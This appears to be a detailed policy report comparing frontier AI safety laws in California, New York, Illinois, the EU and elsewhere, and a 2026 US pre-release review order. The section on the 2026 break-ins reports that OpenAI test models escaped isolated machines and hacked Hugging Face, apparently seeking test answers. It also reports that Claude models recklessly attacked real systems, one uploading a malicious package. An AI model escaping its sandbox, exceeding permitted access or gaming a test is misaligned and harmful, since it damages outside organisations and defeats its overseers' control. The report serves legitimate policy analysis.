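On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control and incident response.

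California's law exempts large developers' internal-use summaries and incident reports from public records requests. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a web page from the state's Office of Emergency Services, gives developers information about the summaries. The office's first anonymised account of incidents is due from 1 January 2027. KQED's July 2026 article on the law mentions no penalty, but it covers one group of incidents and is not a survey of enforcement. The New York and Illinois laws could not be enforced in 2026 because neither takes effect before January 2027.

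Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Senator Scott Wiener's office describes the approach of the California expert report, on which SB 53 draws, as "trust, but verify". SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification, because it punishes false statements but someone must first discover that they are false.

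### New York's RAISE Act, before and after

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the act on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to rewrite it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

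The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) resembled SB 1047. The Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repeals that text and replaces it with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word.

| | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute; also models distilled from these for over $5 million | More than 10^26 operations, including later training |
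| Companies with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on training frontier models | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No limit; the developer publishes its risk assessments |
| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Includes theft of weights, failed controls and unrequested autonomous behaviour, if they show an increased risk of critical harm | The four kinds in SB 53 |
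| Test records | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | No such duty |
| Internal use | Under the same ban as release | Regular risk summaries to the state |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amendments to New York's RAISE Act removed the only rule that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. They also removed the provision on distillation, which had closed a known gap in compute thresholds. In return, New York gained a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services. The office can write new reporting rules, and large developers will pay for it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the California law has no such funding arrangement.

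The amended act forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the company does not have to wait for approval. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The company must renew it every two years or when the details change. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file.

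### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act copies most of California's definitions and adds an audit requirement, which California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act lack. New York lawmakers had also proposed an audit requirement but dropped it before the RAISE Act passed. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, which governments made trustworthy through safeguards rather than bans (quoted in the Daily Herald).

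A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It can see all the material it reasonably needs, including the full text of documents the developer published with redactions. The developer may require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

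The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material departures and the reasons for them, and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The company can withhold the redacted parts even if officials ask to see the report, whereas SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the full text.

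An audit of this kind can find broken promises. If a company's framework commits it to run an uplift study on every new model and it skips one to meet a launch date, the public would probably never know, but an auditor who asked for the study would find it missing. If the framework promises only to "consider" such studies, the auditor would have no violation to find, because the act has auditors check whether the company complied with its duties, not whether its framework would keep anyone safe.

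### The three laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Every three months, or as agreed with the state | Every three months, or as agreed with the state |
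| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
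| Notice of a training run | None | None | None |

None of the three states requires a developer to announce a training run. In all three, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a covered model, so some duties begin before release. A large company that starts its first such run in New York or Illinois in 2027 will need a disclosure statement on file, which will show officials that it develops frontier models but not what it is training or when. Both states let officials decide what further information the statement must contain, so officials might be able to ask about planned runs without a new law.

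### Testing the definitions on the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack with their usual safety filters off. The models ran on isolated machines whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently reasoning that it might hold the test answers. KQED reported more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

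Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Claude models had been told that their targets were simulated, but a set-up mistake had given the models internet access, and they broke into real systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to conceal anything.

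SB 53 was the only one of the three laws in force at the time, and on these facts it did not require a report of the Claude incidents. Its categories for model weights and loss of control require death or injury, and none is known to have occurred. No damage near $1 billion has come to light, so no catastrophic risk had materialised. The remaining category requires a model to deceive its own developer, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to.

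The OpenAI case is less clear. Under the law, deception can be reportable without any injury, and the exclusion for tests applies only to those designed to provoke deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED's article omits these details when it describes the law as covering only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and as excluding the kind of test that OpenAI was running. OpenAI's models plainly got around the company's controls, but it is arguable whether exploiting a software flaw counts as a "deceptive technique", and a company that wanted to stay silent would have a reasonable case. OpenAI did disclose the incident publicly, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement.

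The two earlier bills give a different result:

| Text | Status in summer 2026 | Report of the Claude incidents required? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Not yet in force | No; it uses the same definition |
| SB 315 | Signed but not yet in force | No; it uses the same definition |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Replaced before it took effect | Probably, within 72 hours |
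| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Probably, within 72 hours |

Both earlier texts covered a critical failure of technical controls if it was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. A model that breaks into real companies while its developer believes the model is in a simulation fits that description fairly well, though a developer could dispute how much the risk had grown. The original RAISE Act would have taken effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. If she had not insisted on the rewrite, Anthropic would probably have had to inform New York's attorney general and its homeland security division within three days of learning the facts.

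All of this assumes the models counted as frontier models. If a developer had trained one of them with less than 10^26 operations, none of the three enacted laws would require the developer to report the model's actions, however serious. California and Illinois only encourage developers to report such cases.

Officials might still have learned of the incidents in other ways. If a company assessed a break-in as a catastrophic risk from internal use, its next filing with the Office of Emergency Services should include a summary. According to Mission Local, outside auditors did much of the research into the break-ins, but only because OpenAI chose to give them access. Mission Local also reports that frontier models at Meta entered other organisations' systems, and that SB 53 did not cover those cases either.

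A narrow definition has some merit, since developers' controls often fail in small ways and trivial reports could overwhelm a state office with few specialists. But the earlier bills already limited trivial reports by requiring evidence of increased risk. The report is also short, consisting of the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description and, in California, whether internal use was involved. Near misses are the least harmful source of warnings about a technology that has not yet caused a catastrophe, and the enacted laws let developers choose whether to report most of them. Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong, but did not regard the work as finished.

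### The patchwork argument and the December 2025 order

Companies that operate nationwide complain that every state can write its own rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* records the same worry about the original New York bill. A developer would need lawyers in each state and might have to run different tests or keep different records for the same model.

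California, New York and Illinois have largely copied one another's laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result "a de facto national compliance standard". The laws share the same compute and revenue thresholds, four kinds of incident and ten topics for the safety framework. A developer can satisfy all three by following the strictest rule on each point, which means reporting within 72 hours, filing two disclosure statements and hiring one auditor. The audit is the only large extra cost, and it arises because Illinois chose to require more, not because the laws conflict.

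The complaint that state rules differ is more convincing as a prediction. New York's new office can add requirements by regulation. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, so the states' thresholds could diverge. Other states may also write different laws, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom offered SB 53 as a blueprint. To limit these differences, California and Illinois bar their cities from adding their own rules, and all three states let officials accept reports made under an equivalent federal standard in place of the state's.

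President Trump sided with the companies in his executive order of 11 December 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), he called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "50 discordant State ones", and told federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in its way. The Department of Justice is responsible for these challenges, and the RAISE Act could be a target, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

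A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The department would have to convince a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and the law's cost alone is not enough. The free-speech objection to the BIS proposal is stronger against these state laws, because developers must publish their own assessments of a contested danger instead of sending them to an agency in confidence. The states can answer that each company chooses its own methods and capability levels, and that the leading developers published such frameworks before any law required them.

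The order did not stop the states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, SB 53 took effect on schedule in January, and Pritzker signed SB 315 in July. New York weakened its law after the order, but Hochul had already agreed to the changes when she signed the bill, citing its vagueness. Congress could preempt all three laws with a single statute, and several federal bills proposed this in 2026.

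## 2024–2026: binding notification and risk assessment in the European Union and elsewhere

Unlike the three US state laws, the EU's AI Act requires developers to notify officials when they are training a very large model. The Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in all member states. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. These duties cover any developer that puts a model on the EU market, and developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before doing so. Because the Act was written for AI, its duties do not raise the question, as the BIS proposal did, of whether an old statute could cover AI.

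### How a model comes to count as a systemic risk

The Act has two tiers of duties. Under Article 53, all providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify even at 10^24 FLOP, because it does one narrow task.

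The upper tier covers models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that arises from the most capable models and can spread through products built on them. Article 55 requires their providers to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Open-source developers are exempt from some lower-tier duties unless their model has systemic risk.

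The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure this before training, so the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The Commission can amend the 10^25 figure when better algorithms or chips make it out of date.

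The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. With the notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and should supply measured or forecast test scores. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model that needs them still carries the risk. The upper-tier duties apply unless and until the Commission accepts the argument.

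This right of rebuttal partly answers the objection that fixed compute thresholds cover more and more unremarkable models as AI advances. The Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time. A developer that trains a mediocre model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2027 therefore has a reasonable case for an exemption.

The Commission can also designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include test results and the number of users as well as compute. From six months after designation, the provider can request a reassessment if it has new reasons. Designation could catch an efficient model that the compute threshold would miss, but usually only late, because officials receive no notice that such a model is in training.

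The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets. The Commerce Department's 2024 survey produced no such list.

### Counting before the run starts

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 clarify when a developer learns that a model will meet the threshold. They do not bind companies but show how the Commission will enforce the Act. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the total training compute before the large pre-training run begins, because they reserve their chips in advance. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period starts.

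A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting compute throughout the model's life, because later fine-tuning adds to the total. The rules allow a 30% error in the estimate, so the true figure for a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

Under the guidelines, every operation counts equally regardless of numerical precision, so a developer cannot reduce its compute total by using lower-precision arithmetic. The rules are more lenient for distillation, because a developer that trains a model on a larger model's answers need not count the compute used to train the larger model.

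Imagine an American developer that plans a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP for 2027. It has 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second each, and they reach 40% of that speed:

6 × 10^25 ÷ (20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 7.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 87 days

The company has also signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which supplies the deadlines for its safety framework and its final report.

| Date | Event |
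|---|---|
| 11 January | Managers approve the run, with an estimate of 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 25 January | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 22 February | Last day to confirm the safety framework, four weeks after the notice |
| 1 March | Last day to give officials the full framework, five business days later; pre-training starts |
| March to May | Quick tests at points fixed in advance |
| 27 May | Pre-training ends |
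| June to August | Post-training, full risk assessment and outside evaluation |
| 15 September | Release in the EU; officials receive the model report |

The developer would not have had to report this run to BIS, because it is below 10^26 operations. The European rules do cover it, but the notice only has to contain the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and the method behind it. The guidelines do not require the dates of the run, the location of the cluster or the protection of the weights, all of which interested American officials. The developer also does not have to wait for an answer. If it had started training on 12 January, the Commission might have learned of the run almost two weeks later.

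The Act may not cover models used only inside the company that trained them, the kind that worried Kwon and Casper. It defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they are placed on the market. The Commission treats a model's life as starting with pre-training, which covers the months before a planned release. But a company that trained a model only for its own staff could argue that it had never become a provider, and the EU courts would make the final decision.

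### The Code of Practice, step by step

Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, sets out a method. Independent experts wrote it after several rounds of comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the chapter on safety and security. Markus Anderljung, who led the writing of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was one of the vice-chairs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

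The company first writes a safety framework that defines tiers of risk, explains why it would accept one tier and not another, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. It also forecasts when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. This forecast gives officials an estimate of when a dangerous ability may arrive, which a training notification does not. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident or near miss that casts doubt on it. Officials receive the text without redactions, whereas California's law requires only a public version.

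To identify risks, every signatory must examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights, and write scenarios for each risk it finds. The four required risks include loss of control, whereas NIST's drafts on misuse had excluded models that act without instructions.

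**Analysis.** The company collects general evidence, such as records of past incidents and forecasts of falling training costs, and tests the model. It then works out how the model could cause harm and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. These steps resemble the parts of an assessment in NIST's drafts. Analysis continues after release, because the company must keep monitoring how people use the model.

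To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company compares its estimate with its own risk tiers, allowing a margin of safety. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or hold the model back. The company chooses the limit, as it does under the state laws, but the code requires it to justify that choice to a regulator who has read the full text and can demand changes. This gives the company less room to set an easy standard.

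Developers mitigate risk through safeguards on the model's behaviour, such as filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse some requests, monitoring its use and releasing it to a few customers first. They also use security measures to protect the weights against outside thieves and disloyal employees.

Before release, the company submits a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the risk acceptable. The company can delay the full report briefly if it submits an interim version.

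Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model. The code exempts a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed, and a company that searched early but found no suitable evaluator. The second exemption could matter considerably, because the Commission concedes that the market for outside evaluators is still developing and that their methods may be inconsistent.

**Incident reports.** The deadline depends on the harm:

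| Event involving the model | First report due after the company learns of the model's role |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

California's SB 53 covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. The Commission counts any serious cybersecurity breach related to the model or its infrastructure, even if nobody is hurt, and its examples include cyberattacks and a model that copies its own weights elsewhere. The break-ins of summer 2026 fit this wording better than they fit SB 53. An attack carried out by a model is hard to describe as unrelated to it, though OpenAI or Anthropic could argue that the breach did not concern the model's own infrastructure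 because the breached computers belonged to other organisations.

### Who signed and who refused

A company can comply with the Act without signing the code, but it then has to show its compliance by other means, for example by comparing its measures with the code's. It can also expect more requests for information. The Commission trusts signatories more and, if it fines one, may reduce the amount because of commitments the company has kept.

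Euronews (2025) reported 26 early signatories to the EU's AI code of practice, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Anthropic and those five. Google signed with reservations because it feared slow approvals, the exposure of trade secrets and departures from European copyright law, according to The AI Track's *26 Tech Firms Back EU AI Code as Enforcement Begins*.

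Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that matters for oversight of training. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes the company as saying it "supports AI safety". TechInformed reports that xAI accused the rest of the code of "overreach". It also reports that no Chinese company was on the first list of signatories.

Meta refused to sign any of the code, saying that it restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, also objected that the text was legally vague and went further than the law. His complaint has some force, because the Commission uses the code to assess even companies that reject it. However, a voluntary code cannot add legal duties, so in that sense Meta lost nothing by staying out.

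### What the AI Office can do since August 2026

In the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. The AI Office collected information and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says these dialogues remain its first choice and may intensify. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to compel cooperation that it previously had to request.

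*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes escalating powers. Article 91 lets officials demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or the scientific panel raises an alert, Article 92 lets officials or independent experts evaluate the model themselves. Article 93 lets officials require a provider to comply with the Act, add safeguards, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

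The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Detailed rules followed on 10 August. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), officials can ask for at least as much access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure as the provider's own employees have. They can also tell the provider to switch off logs that would show what the officials are testing, which makes it harder for the company to prepare for their questions. When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider any contracts the experts have had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

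The same rules let the Commission order interim measures, including measures that keep a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so if it has initial evidence of a breach and the matter is urgent, for instance because of an imminent threat of serious harm to health. Developers still need no permission to train or release a model, but the Commission can block a release, which Biden's order gave officials no way to do.

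### The first requests

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests were the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act and came a few weeks after the disclosures about models that had broken into real systems. A spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). The Commission did not name the recipients and described the requests as a step before a possible formal investigation.

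Probably fewer than 30 companies had to answer questions about safety. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen's interview with the news site Euractiv, reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. In separate requests, selected developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

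These questions cover much of what BIS had planned to ask each quarter, and they are backed by the threat of a large fine. As of early September the Commission had announced neither findings nor a formal investigation, so it is not yet clear what it will do about an unsatisfactory answer. American politics may affect that decision. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the new powers could worsen already tense relations with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

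### Enough people to read the reports

The AI Office had more than 140 employees before enforcement began, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* takes these figures from Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament who asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that another 38 people were joining to monitor AI companies. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

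Christoph considers the office badly under-resourced. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, or nearly two for each person in a 40-person safety unit. The real workload is smaller, because some of these models are obsolete or not on sale in Europe. Still, a full evaluation of one frontier model could occupy several specialists for weeks, and companies release new versions every few months.

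The scientific panel's members advise the office but do not work for it full time, so they help more with expertise than with daily supervision. The office also receives tips through a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build products on someone else's model. A tip from a well-informed employee may be more useful to a small regulator than many routine documents.

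### What the Omnibus delayed

While the model rules were taking effect, the EU postponed another large part of the AI Act. Industry had pressed for a greater delay. Euronews (2025) reported that the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral AI, had asked for a two-year pause before key obligations began.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, delayed the main rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules for systems with sensitive uses such as hiring, education and policing moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the new date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028. The law attributes the delay to technical standards, and the national authorities that would apply them, being behind schedule.

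The affected uses include critical infrastructure, where the high-risk list covers AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic, digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude software that only improves efficiency or convenience. The chlorine software at a water utility would probably still qualify, because its failure could endanger health, but its supplier now has until December 2027 to meet the rules on risk management and human oversight. Until then, Europe has stricter rules for companies that train frontier models than for those that sell AI to operate water systems.

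The duties for general-purpose models did not change, and neither did the enforcement date of 2 August 2026. The law firm WSGR notes that models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This grace period was already in the original Act.

The Omnibus made one change to the model rules, removing the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the Union through a legal act. The Commission can therefore no longer extend the code in this way to companies that declined to sign it, such as Meta. The law also confirms that following a code creates no legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

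At the same time, the AI Office became responsible for supervising AI systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Omnibus calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but leaves funding to the EU's budget negotiations.

### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

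Few governments outside the EU and the US states have placed comparable duties on model developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, that host no frontier developer by the paper's definition. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law, and no provision outside the EU obliged developers to have their models evaluated.

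South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is fairly close to the European model. A company whose AI system took at least 10^26 operations to train and meets further criteria in a government decree must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The law does not require advance notice of a training run. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That sum is tiny for a company that can afford a run of that size, so the law depends on companies' concern for their reputation and their relations with the ministry.

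China regulates generative AI services offered to the public rather than the training of models. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers whose services could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. The measures set no compute threshold, so a small chatbot may need a filing while a huge model used only inside a company does not. The rules largely concern content, including political content. However, the authorities can suspend a service, which gives them more direct control over release than most governments have.

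The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tested models jointly with its American counterpart in 2024, relies on developers' consent to examine frontier models. The government said in July 2024 that it would legislate for the most powerful models, but the institute has expanded its testing without any law requiring developers to take part. Voluntary access can still produce useful evidence. Schwab and colleagues cite the institute's July 2026 account of 19 cases in ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

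| | Trigger | Notice of a training run | Risk assessment | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Within two weeks of knowing | Required, including model tests | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal |
| South Korea | 10^26 operations and further criteria | None | Required; results go to the ministry | Up to 30 million won |
| China | Public service that could influence opinion | None | Security assessment and filing | Penalties under other laws; suspension |
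| United Kingdom | None in statute | None | Voluntary tests with the institute | None specific to frontier models |

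## June to August 2026: voluntary government review before release

In early 2026 the United States, like the United Kingdom, tested frontier models only when their developers agreed. Insurance Journal (2026) describes a voluntary Commerce Department programme to evaluate models before release. Its members included Google, Microsoft and xAI. That summer the White House added a second voluntary process and gave the main decision in it to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

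### Claude Mythos Preview

The change began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic warned that it was adept at finding software flaws, which hackers could use against critical computer networks (The Journal). Such a flaw is a mistake in a program's code that lets an intruder read data or take control of a machine. If a criminal finds the flaw before the software's maker can find and repair it, every computer running the program is at risk.

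Anthropic gave access only to a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks, which could then look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that the company added 150 organisations on 2 June. He also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of Wall Street banks about the model at an urgent meeting soon after the April announcement.

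By early May the White House was considering a plan for the Pentagon to test the safety of models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Some officials publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines (Tech Policy Press). This was a large change for an administration that had revoked Biden's reporting duty on its first day. But it was consistent with Lutnick's June 2025 instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks", because Anthropic was now warning about a model that already existed.

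Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Biden's order had asked developers whether their models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but its interim threshold would have covered Mythos only if Anthropic had used more than 10^26 operations to train it.

### From 90 days to 30

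The draft order of May 2026 would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before other partners received it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm. Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives but cancelled the event. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* links the cancellation to calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other industry leaders. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

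He signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) found the order's text nearly identical to the draft Politico had published on 22 May, although news reports called it scaled back. BGR identifies two notable changes. The review period fell to 30 days, and the Secretary of Commerce joined the officials the lead agencies had to consult.

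The shorter period mattered to developers because they release new versions every few months, and a 90-day review could take up much of the time in which a model is ahead of its rivals. The shorter period also gives testers less time. According to the Congressional Research Service, possible gaps in the order include a review too short to find the risks, narrow criteria, and developers who decline to take part.

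### How the review works

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the process. The NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA were to act for the last two. The order sets out these steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
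2. Officials assess the model's "advanced cyber capabilities" with a classified set of tests, and the director of the NSA decides whether it is covered, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the developer.
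4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that will get early access.

The order leaves the agencies to decide how well a model must perform to be covered. They may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although many news reports described the period as a review before public release. The order does not define these partners or limit how long they can have the model to themselves. If a developer gives a model to officials on 1 September, to its partners on 1 October and to everyone on 29 October, officials have it 30 days before the partners and 58 days before the public. The order does not make clear when officials' access should begin if the developer has no partners and releases the model to everyone at once.

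Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority to require a licence, but it does not take away their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The clause is therefore narrower than the explicit ban on an FDA for AI that Tech Policy Press takes it to be.

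### Patches for power, water and finance

Most of the order's deadlines concern computer security rather than model review. Section 2 gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with the NSA, CISA and willing companies. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). It is based in the Treasury, and open-source software providers also take part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

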